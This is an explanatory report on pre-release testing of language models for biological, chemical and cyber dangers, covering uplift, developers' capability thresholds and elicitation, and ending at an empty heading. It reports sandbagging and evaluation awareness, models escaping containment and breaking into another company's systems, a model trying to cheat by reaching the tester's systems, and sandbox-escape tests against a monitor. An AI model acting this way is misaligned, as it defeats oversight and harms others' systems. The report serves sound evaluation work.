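# Testing language models for dangerous capabilities before release, and the limits of that testing

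## What is tested before release, and why

Before a new language model goes on general release, AI developers and outside evaluators test whether it could help someone cause harm on a very large scale. This is called dangerous-capability testing, and it focuses mostly on biological and chemical weapons. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text of its own, including computer code and instructions to other software. Testers concentrate on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, because new abilities usually appear there first. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, run many of the tests themselves and publish results in a system card, a report released with the model.

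Much of what a model can tell people about biology is also in textbooks, so testers look for uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it explained uplift similarly, as help towards serious harm that a malicious person could not have got from other sources, such as a search engine.

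### From training to launch

Development starts with a long training run in which the model learns to predict text. The developer then trains it further by rewarding good answers and successfully completed tasks, a method called reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes using this method to get the company's models to reason at length before they reply. Along the way, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints or snapshots. Two snapshots of the same model can differ in what they can do and in what they will agree to do, so it matters which one a tester used. The version the developer intends to release is called the launch candidate.

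The developer also trains the model to decline hazardous requests, which is a model-level safeguard because it is part of the model itself. System-level safeguards operate outside the model. They include account checks, monitoring of use, and classifiers, which are separate programs that label requests or answers as hazardous and can block them. Either kind of safeguard can decline or block a harmless request, such as a student's homework question, which is called over-refusal. The opposite failure is giving help that the safeguards should prevent, and an input that causes this is called a jailbreak.

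Employees normally use a new model before the public does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's path into research, where the company keeps the model in isolated computing environments, then internal deployment, then external deployment. Before staff could use GPT-6 Astra as a coding agent (a model that carries out programming work by itself), OpenAI tested whether it behaved as intended. The company then restricted access for an initial period before widening it.

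Outside testers often join this process late and work fast. SecureBio, an independent evaluator that specialises in biological risk, gives its timeline in the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It got access to the model on October 26, sent OpenAI preliminary findings on October 30, received updated launch-candidate versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17, 22 days after SecureBio got access. That is enough time for automated tests and some expert questioning, but it leaves little time for an uplift trial, which compares people who have a model with people who do not, particularly if the participants have to do laboratory work.

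### Capability tests and safeguard tests

Capability tests measure what a model could help a malicious user do if it had no safeguards, while safeguard tests measure whether refusals, filters and other protections would stop that user. System cards now report the two separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has one section assessing biological and chemical capabilities and another on safeguards.

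SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows why models are also tested without their safeguards. One of its tests measures whether a model can get around the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch orders for dangerous material. Every version with full production safeguards refused every request on this test. From that result alone, no one could tell whether the model lacked the ability or was declining to use it. SecureBio also tested a version with no biological safeguards, which scored about 70%, showing that the model had the ability.

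Testing ability alone can also miss weaknesses in a model's protections. On the same test, the unprotected GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than its unprotected predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. But when SecureBio examined an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with only the classifiers turned off, the model hardly ever refused, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused every time. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. The classifiers would have blocked those requests in the meantime, but SecureBio points out that a user might jailbreak a classifier and that developers sometimes turn classifiers off for trusted customers.

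For this reason testers try to get the same model in more than one form.

| Version under test | Trained refusals | Filters | What a tester can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only variant (SecureBio's "railfree") | Absent | Off | What the model could do for a user whom nothing stopped |
| Model with filters off | Present | Off | Whether the model itself declines |
| Production version | Present | On | Whether a user of the actual product gets hazardous help |

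Reasoning about whether a release is safe usually starts with the capability test, whenever that test is run. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, explains why. If a model without safeguards could not remove the main obstacles to an attack, the developer does not have to rely on safeguards to keep that risk low. If it could, the safety of the release depends on the safeguards, so they need testing too.

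The Forum describes several ways of measuring capability, which differ mostly in how much effort they take and how closely they resemble a real attack. The easiest is to compare the new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe enough to release. A developer can also test whether the model would remove a particular bottleneck, such as a lack of laboratory skill. The most demanding option is to simulate a large part of the sequence of steps in an attack, for example by having novices attempt a harmless substitute task with and without the model. Comparing scores stops working at saturation, when models score so high that the test can no longer distinguish between them or rule out danger.

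Low scores can also mislead. A model may do badly on a capability test because it refused some of the questions, which is one reason for using a helpful-only variant, or because the testers put too little effort into elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance. The Frontier Model Forum lists a further possibility, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. Sandbagging has become harder to dismiss as models show more evaluation awareness, meaning they recognise or suspect they are being tested. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra had.

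The simplest way to test safeguards is to give the model hazardous requests and count how many it refuses, then give it harmless requests and count how many it wrongly refuses. Red teamers go further and look for weaknesses by trying to get harmful help in any way they can think of. OpenAI ran several of its safety and jailbreak tests on GPT-6 Astra without the outer filters, so that strong filters could not hide weaknesses in the model itself.

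### Why biology gets most of the attention

A pathogen can spread from person to person, so the harm may not be limited by how much of it an attacker makes. Much of the difficulty of making a biological weapon is also in the knowledge and laboratory skill required, and a model can supply the knowledge and perhaps partly substitute for the skill. Chemical weapons do not reproduce, so the harm depends on how much someone can make and disperse, but developers generally assess chemistry together with biology.

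Carter Musheno argues in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that AI cannot give an ordinary user enriched uranium, specialised facilities or a functioning nuclear weapons programme. A state that already has scientists and a civilian nuclear industry might gain more.

Cyberattacks face almost none of these physical barriers because they happen entirely on computers, and model capabilities have advanced fastest in this area. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Cyberattacks are arguably now a more pressing problem than biological weapons, but biology remains central to weapons testing because the worst case is so bad and because human vulnerability to disease can't be patched like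 a software flaw.

Harmful uses of biology are also hard to separate from beneficial ones, because a vaccine researcher and someone with worse intentions can ask the same question, and the same skill can speed up both kinds of work. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, on a prediction task from gene-therapy research. The model did better than programs specialised for proteins, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. The company saw this as promising for medicine but also as a reason for caution, because the same ability could help someone trying to design a dangerous virus.

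How much any of this matters depends on who is using the model. CSIS treats a capability as dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a particular actor, and those constraints vary a great deal:

- **Novices** have little or no scientific training. They lack knowledge, practical skill, materials and a place to work. A model can explain things and help with troubleshooting, but it cannot do the bench work for them.
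- **Trained people**, such as someone with a science degree and laboratory experience, already have some of the skills. A model might fill particular gaps in their knowledge or save them months of failed attempts.
- **World-leading specialists** are few, and they can do things that others cannot. The worry here is that a model could stand in for them, so that a capable group without such a person could attempt something new.

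Organisations and states may have money, equipment and staff from all of these groups. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its two capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a written description of an ability, and once a model may have that ability, the developer must add safeguards or hold back release. CB-1 covers helping people with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 covers replacing the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

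The evidence on whether models help novices is mixed. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model were much more likely to write a feasible laboratory plan than non-experts with only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial of models from mid-2025 that found no significant effect on whether participants completed a multi-step task. A model may help novices write a plan well before it helps them carry one out. The models in the trial are more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about current models.

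CSIS describes work published in August 2026 in which researchers used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. The project needed specialists, purpose-built models and extensive laboratory screening, so a novice could not easily repeat it. The result is better evidence of what a well-equipped team can now do.

The choice of actor also affects the safeguards. A filter with a narrow list of topics has a fair chance of catching a novice who wants a weapon, because the novice is likely to ask for something recognisable, but a trained biologist can ask questions that look like ordinary research. Anthropic gave two reasons for no longer being sure that a narrow biological filter was enough. It was concerned about well-resourced malicious actors, and models had become better at real scientific tasks.

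### A short history

Testing for dangerous capabilities became a visible part of a major release with GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI brought in more than fifty outside experts, in fields including biological risk and cybersecurity, to probe the model before launch. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether the model could operate and copy itself without human help and found that it could not do so effectively. Most of this testing was expert red teaming. No company had yet published a policy on what it would have to do if a model got a bad result.

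The first such policies were Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published that December. OpenAI says it published its framework well before any model came near the levels of capability that concern it now. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have since published frameworks too. They differ in detail, but all of them tie decisions about safeguards or further development to the results of capability tests.

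Those commitments first had practical consequences for biology in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with additional protections against biological and chemical misuse because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, though it had not established that it had. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, dated July 17, describes a similar decision. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run programs on a user's behalf, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, while saying that it lacked definitive evidence. High, the level below Critical, is the level at which OpenAI's policy calls for extra safeguards before release. In August, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way. Both companies were in effect treating doubt about whether a model was dangerous as sufficient reason to add safeguards.

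### Where things stand in late 2026

OpenAI first gave models high risk ratings as a precaution for single launches, but now does so routinely. It treated all three of its GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. GPT-6.2, released in November, is also Critical for cybersecurity and is High for biology and chemistry, meaning OpenAI thinks it can give a novice meaningful help with a known biological or chemical threat. Mowshowitz, who reviews each model's system card in detail, doubts that the GPT-6.2 models deserve a Critical rating in biology, but is not confident that they don't.

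Anthropic has gone further in splitting access. In April 2026 it gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and companies that run critical software. Two months later it released the next version to the public as Fable 5, behind filters, while approved partners got Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), when a request to the public version looks risky, the system hands it to a less capable model. At launch this applied to most requests about biology and chemistry, because Anthropic accepted overly broad filters to release the model sooner. It also planned a trusted access programme to give selected life-science researchers the model without the biology and chemistry filters.

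Customers complained about the interruptions, and Anthropic adjusted the filters with its next models in September. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), medical and biology questions would now trigger 85% fewer interventions. The filters could have become better at distinguishing harmless questions from hazardous ones, or they could simply be letting more through. A tester would also need the results on hazardous requests to know which.

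## How developers decide what counts as dangerous

Before developers can test a model for danger, they have to describe the danger. They usually do this with a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm, which weapon they would use and what currently stops them. Developers then use the threat model to set a capability threshold. They gather evidence on whether a new model has reached the threshold, and decide which safeguards the model needs or whether to release it at all.

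### Threat models

Anthropic bases each of its thresholds on one threat model. CB-1 covers a person with basic scientific training making a known weapon, and CB-2 covers a well-funded team making a new one without the specialist it would normally need. Anthropic explains this division in an August 2026 document, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company presumes that well-resourced groups can already make known weapons, so AI would help them little with those, but that it might help them make new ones. Mowshowitz mostly rejects the distinction, because making a task much easier still matters when a group could have managed it anyway.

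Anthropic also made rough estimates for the second threat model: a 1–10% chance that a given threat actor would try to develop such a weapon, a 1–10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone would then use the weapon or release it by accident. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 per actor per decade. With ten such actors, the range would be roughly 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which matches the lowest and highest overall estimates that Mowshowitz relays.

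The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, so the range is little help in deciding whether to release a particular model. Mowshowitz thinks even the top is too low, especially for accidental release. He also asks whether the chance of success should depend on how much help AI gives. Capability tests mainly inform that chance, and the rest of the estimate depends on judgements about people and states.

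### The thresholds as written

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, took effect on July 8. Under it, a model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind.

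Anthropic uses footnotes to make CB-2 more specific. The weapon must be capable of consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. The team might have millions of dollars and help from people with recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model must enable the team to complete the whole project, from designing the agent to dispersing it. The team must also be one that would have needed to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists if the best available AI models were those of 2023.

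OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses the levels High and Critical. The table gives Critical in its wording for cybersecurity, which OpenAI applied to GPT-6 Astra.

| Threshold | Who or what has the ability | What the model makes possible | What the developer plans to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Making or obtaining, and deploying, a known weapon | Keep filters, access controls and security at least as strong as its existing ones |
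| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-funded team without a world-leading specialist | Designing and deploying a new weapon, from start to finish | Extend those protections to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats |
| OpenAI, High (biology and chemistry) | A novice | Creating a known biological or chemical threat, with meaningful help that the novice would not otherwise have had | Hold back release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
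| OpenAI, Critical (cybersecurity) | The model itself, with little or no human direction | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Require safeguards during development too, even if no release is planned |

Anthropic separates these plans from what it recommends for the whole industry. At CB-2, it wants developers to show convincingly that their models do not much raise the odds of an attack on this scale. In practice, this means that even well-staffed groups should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or to do catastrophic harm with a stolen copy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic used to present some of these recommendations as its own commitments. It now firmly commits to maintaining at least its existing level of protection at the chemical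 and biological thresholds. If a model were found to have reached CB-2, Anthropic would therefore be bound to less than it thinks the risk calls for.

The evidence comes from automated tests, uplift trials and expert red teaming on several snapshots of a model. At Anthropic, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer approves the decisions. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the process. At both companies, someone has to judge whether mixed evidence meets the criteria written in a policy.

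### How the threshold for novel weapons changed

Developers can change the wording of a threshold. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold above CB-1 for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. By February 2026, version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applied the threshold to models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make and deploy weapons. The current wording, about substituting for scarce expertise, dates from May 26, 2026.

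Anthropic (2026) lists the new wording in its log of policy versions, where it explains only that the new threshold would "better track the threat model of concern". The August risk report did not introduce the wording, though many readers learned of it from coverage of that report, including The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

The revision lowered the potential damage required for CB-2 but raised the level of help a model must provide. The February threshold required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19, and damage on the same scale is now enough. In February, any significant help to a capable team could count, but now the model has to substitute for a rare specialist.

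The second change seems to have mattered more. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, a few weeks after the revision, it judged that the model did not reach CB-2. In the same summary, Anthropic said that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. That might have met the threshold under the February wording, depending on how destructive the resulting weapon could be. The Next Web found both judgments again in the August report, which said that Anthropic's models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

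A reasonable argument for the narrower wording is that almost any good research assistant saves an expert team time, so a threshold based on significant help could cover models that do little to bring a new weapon closer. Mowshowitz accepts that replacing a specialist is a sensible main scenario, but worries about considering only that one. He also notes that a group may be held up by one or two problems, which a model could solve without being close to a world-leading expert.

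Mowshowitz's larger objection is to changing rules when a decision is pending. Developers were originally supposed to promise in advance to take a certain step if a model could do a certain thing. He now expects companies to revise a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and to treat a plainly risky model as though it had crossed the threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. Even so, outsiders relying on a written threshold can't be sure the developer will keep it when a model reaches it.

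### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

A developer can rule out a danger by showing that a model falls clearly short of a threshold, or rule it in by showing that the model has reached it. The evidence is often too weak to show either, and the outcome then depends on which one the developer has to prove.

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped using a system of tests specified in advance and began requiring evidence that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on May 14, 2025 allowed release under the ordinary safeguards only if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise, the model needed stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

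When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for giving dangerous help to people with basic training, so Claude Opus 4 became the first model to get the stronger safeguards. If the policy had required Anthropic to show that the model had reached the threshold, the same evidence would have allowed a release with ordinary safeguards.

The ASL-3 safeguards included classifiers and tighter security against theft of the model. In the same May version, Anthropic narrowed the security requirement to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a widely usable jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than a stolen copy.

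Developers have good reasons to treat a model as dangerous before they have proof. The most direct test of CB-1 would be to have people with basic training try to make a real weapon. Nobody can responsibly do that, so testers use harmless substitutes and written questions, which leave room for doubt. If a developer wrongly assumes that a model is safe, the result could be a catastrophe, while wrongly treating it as dangerous mostly costs money and blocks legitimate work.

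The precautionary approach also weakens the incentive to find out how dangerous a model actually is. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold if suitable safeguards are already in place. The public then learns that the model has the safeguards for CB-1, but not how far above or below the threshold it is.

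Confirming a danger is easier in cybersecurity, because testers can let a model attack real software in a contained environment and see whether the attack works. Even so, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards on preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026. It confirmed the rating in September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead and that OpenAI is also rewriting the framework that contains its thresholds.

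### Recent judgements on CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic still treats its recent models as having reached the CB-1 threshold, even though it is not certain that they have. In the summary of the September 2026 system card, Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, but its detailed discussion is more cautious. There, Anthropic writes that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes the threshold, that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as doing so, and that Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than they were. It concludes from the test results that the model "may" pass the threshold.

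Anthropic handles doubt differently at CB-2. It determined "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 does not cross this threshold, citing the model's poor strategic judgement, weak original ideas, misplaced confidence on technical matters, and mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch. No expert in the company's exercises has yet rated a model as equal to a world-leading specialist. Anthropic still kept the expanded safeguards from Mythos 5, which restrict biology research that has both beneficial and harmful uses.

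When Anthropic is unsure whether a model crosses CB-1, it treats the model as having crossed, but when it is unsure about CB-2, it records the model as falling short and adds safeguards anyway. The practical difference may be small for now, since the first step Anthropic plans if a model does cross CB-2 is also to extend protections to more kinds of use. The difference matters more for the public record, because a reader who sees only "does not cross CB-2" could easily miss that Anthropic called the June finding on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than those on earlier models.

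Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic also placed it below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that decision but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what result would have changed it. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Anthropic had not said whether 20 days, or 100, would amount to substituting for a specialist. Mowshowitz fears that a series of modest improvements will each look acceptable, and that this method may not catch a sudden jump in advance.

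### Why no score settles the question

Anthropic writes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. In 2024 it stopped specifying tests in advance, arguing that such tests might miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It now prefers to require a strong overall argument that a model is safe. It admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and suggests that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

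This is a fair reason not to fix one test years ahead, but a weaker reason not to state, shortly before testing a particular model, which results would count as crossing the threshold. Anthropic already does something similar for individual CB-1 tests. It treats a result on a virology question set as notable if the model matches the average expert score of 0.221, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Even a score more than double the experts' average doesn't settle whether a model could help someone make a weapon, because answering questions is only part of the task. A list of deciding results for CB-2 would need to cover several kinds of evidence and include rules for weighing them when they conflict.

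Putting a number in a threshold helps only if people agree on what to measure and what to compare it with. Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI that automates research, and in February it tied this to a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Readers found the definition ambiguous because it could refer to researchers' productivity or to the progress they produced. Anthropic clarified it in April and revised it again in July, acknowledging that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

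### Compared with what?

When a developer says a model makes harm a certain number of times more likely, the number depends on the baseline. Suppose a particular kind of group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a weapon with the internet alone. The chance rises to 2 in 10,000 with the best models of 2023, 8 in 10,000 with models already on the market, and 10 in 10,000 with a new model. The new model makes success ten times as likely as the internet alone, five times as likely as the 2023 models, and 1.25 times as likely as the models already on the market. All three comparisons are correct, but a developer could use the last to make a large cumulative change look small.

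In CB-2, Anthropic compares new models with those of 2023, so the baseline doesn't change each time a better model comes out. Anthropic gives no such baseline for its recommendation that threat actors should not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, and no figure for "significantly".

A study of 2025 models, cited by Anthropic, measured an uplift of 1.42 times. Mowshowitz isn't very worried by a figure of that size, because AI speeds up nearly all intellectual work. He would worry about an uplift closer to tenfold, and most of all about people becoming able to do things they couldn't do before. A ratio is almost useless for measuring that last change, because the starting chance of success is close to zero.

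The choice of baseline is most contentious when the comparison is with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, or add filters to them. If an open-weight model already gives an attacker the same help as a new model would, releasing the new model behind good filters adds little risk. This added risk is called marginal risk, and it is sensible to consider it when deciding on a single release. But the comparison needs evidence that the open-weight model is equally useful for the hazardous task, and similar scores on general benchmarks don't establish that.

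Marginal risk can stay low while total risk rises. If each developer compares its new model with the best one already available, every release may add only a little risk, and no developer has to account for the total. Anthropic's risk report covers both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk given other developers' models, which at least lets readers compare the two.

In the February rewrite, Anthropic also made some commitments depend on its competitors, arguing that if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such arguments, it will match their overall level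 of risk reduction or delay until it can. Both commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, a category that Anthropic ties to its threshold for automated research, so a model could cross CB-2 without triggering either.

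## How testers find out the most a model can do

When a model completes a hard task, testers learn that it has the ability. If it fails, it might still succeed with better instructions, better tools or more time, so a test score is only a lower bound on the model's ability at that task. Developers who want to rule out a danger therefore need to try thoroughly to elicit the model's best performance, since a malicious user may have months to experiment with a model that the testers had for a few weeks.

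Cheating is an exception, because it can make a model look more able than it is. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research organisation, uses a monitor to catch cheating in its tests and treats the number of cases it finds as a minimum. In one cybersecurity test, a set-up mistake had made the task impossible, and the model tried to cheat by writing and running code on an outside service to reach AISI's testing systems. This attempt set off a security alert, but AISI found no damage and no leak. If the attempt had worked, the results might have recorded the impossible task as solved.

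### Removing refusals

Testers use helpful-only variants so that refusals don't lower the score. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a model that OpenAI released to a limited group in June 2026. OpenAI's biological filters were off during the tests, and SecureBio had access to several checkpoints, including a representative launch candidate and a railfree version of it.

The launch candidate still had its trained refusals. In a protein-design exercise, it got the best results on every task it would attempt, but it refused the highest-level planning steps, so the exercise doesn't show how well it could plan. On SecureBio's DNA-screening test, the launch candidate refused outright while the railfree version set a new record, the same pattern as with GPT-6.2 Astra.

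When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, it found that refusals lowered scores in red teaming, uplift trials and the automated tests for CB-1, so it took several of those results from a helpful-only variant of an earlier snapshot. It ran the automated CB-2 tests on the final version. This detailed account contradicts the summary of the same system card, where Anthropic states that all of these tests used the final snapshot. Anthropic describes the earlier snapshot as representative, but if later training made the model better at biology, the results would not reflect the improvement.

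Even the helpful-only variant refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks that were harmful or dual-use, meaning useful for both good and harm. Anthropic had seen the same with Mythos 5 and doesn't think it changes the conclusions much. It also suspects that the variant's scientific weaknesses were somewhat worse than the ordinary model's, which would make the model look less capable than it is. Weak ideas and poor judgement were among Anthropic's main reasons for placing Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the ordinary model, but says the problem modestly lowers its confidence.

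The measured success rate also depends on how testers count refusals. AISI recently tested whether models could get out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without alerting a monitor. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news account, reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs even with its safeguards off. AISI left those runs out and found that 45% of the remaining attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded. Counting refusals as failures would have cut that to about 16%, assuming the model refused as often in that sandbox as in the others. The lower figure is closer to the success rate someone would get by simply asking, but the 45% figure is a better guide to the model's ability.

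### Tools, computing and repeated attempts

A model needs a harness to search the web, run programs or work on something for hours. The harness is the software that connects the model to tools and returns the results. SecureBio reported some of its results for GPT-5.6 Sol both with and without OpenAI's Codex harness. On a test of niche biology that only a handful of specialists know, the model scored about 68% without Codex. This matches the headline result, so the harness seems to have made little difference on that test. It would probably matter more on tasks that take many steps on a computer. OpenAI suggested ways to get the model's best performance, but SecureBio kept control of its methods.

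Participants in Anthropic's exercises with Mythos 5.1 generally had web search, research tools and a setting that lets the model reason at length. In a later exercise with Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's account as quoted by Mowshowitz, teams had significant operational problems that came from the product and its tools, not necessarily from the model. Anthropic could presumably fix some of those problems without training a better model, so the results may understate what the teams could have done with the same model. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that better prompts and harnesses partly made up for the model's weaknesses, but gaps in knowledge and ideas remained even after persistent effort. Gaps that remain after such effort are stronger evidence of a real limit than a single failed attempt would be.

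Small changes in settings can change which model scores higher. Anthropic updated its software for a set of virology questions so that newer models could use their settings for thinking and effort. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 with the old software and 0.55 with the new, while Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful for CB-1. By the same reasoning, a gap of three or four points between two models means little.

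Testers can also let a model use more computation on each question, usually by letting it write more reasoning and run more programs before it answers. For the gene-therapy prediction task, Anthropic gave each model a powerful graphics chip, 24 hours of tool use and two million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). It told the models to keep working until they were confident that more work wouldn't help.

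Anthropic also varied the resources. In some runs a model had only its own reasoning, and in others it had an existing protein-prediction program or data for training a new one. Mythos 5.1 did best with reasoning alone, but Opus 5 did slightly better than Mythos 5.1 in two of the conditions with training data. A tester who tried only one set-up could have ranked either model above the other.

Models give different answers on different runs, so a single attempt is a poor guide to what they can do. SecureBio ran its specialist-knowledge test at least ten times per model, and Anthropic made eight attempts in each condition of its biological design and prediction tasks. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts on average has about a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of succeeding at least once in eight. The chance of at least one success is more relevant when a user can easily check which answer works, as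 in much computer work. If checking an answer takes weeks in a laboratory, the average success rate is closer to what the user would experience.

What testers can get out of a model also depends heavily on their expertise. Some of Anthropic's science fellows helped red-team Mythos 5.1 and found that they needed their subject knowledge to ask questions that drew out useful information. In another exercise, Anthropic paired each biologist with someone experienced in using language models. It concluded that getting the most scientific help from a model is difficult and error-prone even for experts with extensive experience using these systems.

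Most malicious users would be no better than testers at drawing out a model's full abilities, which is some comfort. But people share techniques and keep learning how to use a model after its release. Outside evaluators also have limited money for the computing that thorough elicitation needs. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) described evaluators under pressure from rising computing costs and the pace of development, just as models were becoming harder to measure.

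### An example: designing RNA

One of Anthropic's CB-2 tests has led to a dispute over whether the model had enough to work with. Dyno Therapeutics, which designs the test, supplies sequences of RNA, a molecule that cells use to carry genetic information. Each sequence comes with a score from an experiment, but Dyno doesn't say what the experiment measured. The participant has to work out what makes a sequence score well, predict the scores of other sequences, and then design new ones to score as high as possible.

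The task is harmless. Anthropic uses it as an early indicator of whether a model can design biological sequences, an ability it considers necessary for several kinds of threat but not sufficient for any. Since 2018, Dyno has given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. The sequences are unpublished, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

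| Who did the task | Time allowed | Token allowance | Earlier attempts to learn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | Two to three hours | None needed | None |
| Model, standard condition | Two hours of tool use | One million | None |
| Model, second condition | 24 hours of tool use | Two million | Eight graded reports by an older model |

In the standard condition, Mythos 5.1 scored above the 75th percentile of human participants on design and above the 90th on prediction. One of its eight runs scored higher on prediction than any human participant.

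Critics think the model might have done even better, and estimate that the humans had 2 to 10 times its resources. They note that a million tokens from Fable 5.1 cost $50, while people with these skills earn about $150 to $250 an hour. Two to three hours of their time would cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times the price of the tokens. That is somewhat above the critics' range, so their estimate is rough.

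The comparison between the model and the people depends on the unit. Measured in time, the model had about as much as the people did. Measured in text, it could produce several long books' worth, far more than anyone could write in three hours. Cost is probably the most useful unit for judging misuse, because someone who wanted more from the model could pay for it.

Anthropic's second condition gives some evidence that the standard score was not the model's best. With more time, twice as many tokens and the eight graded reports, Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. But Anthropic changed all three at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the reports rather than the extra time and tokens.

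Testers could check whether the computing budget limited the model's score by running the task with, say, 250,000 tokens, then 500,000, one million, two million and four million. They would raise the time limit to match, keep the tools and instructions the same, and plot the average score at each step. If the curve were flat by one million tokens, the budget would not have limited the score, and most of the critics' objection would no longer apply. If it were still rising, the published score would understate what the model could do for someone willing to spend a few hundred dollars.

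The curve would also let readers compare people and models at equal cost without agreeing on a single fair budget. It would not show how much a better harness might help, or whether skill at this task carries over to making a weapon.

The critics want Anthropic to publish such results, increase the budget, or justify the one it chose, but they agree that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2. Anthropic's decision depended more on expert judgement than on this task, so a rising curve would weaken its case but not overturn it.

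### Recognising a test

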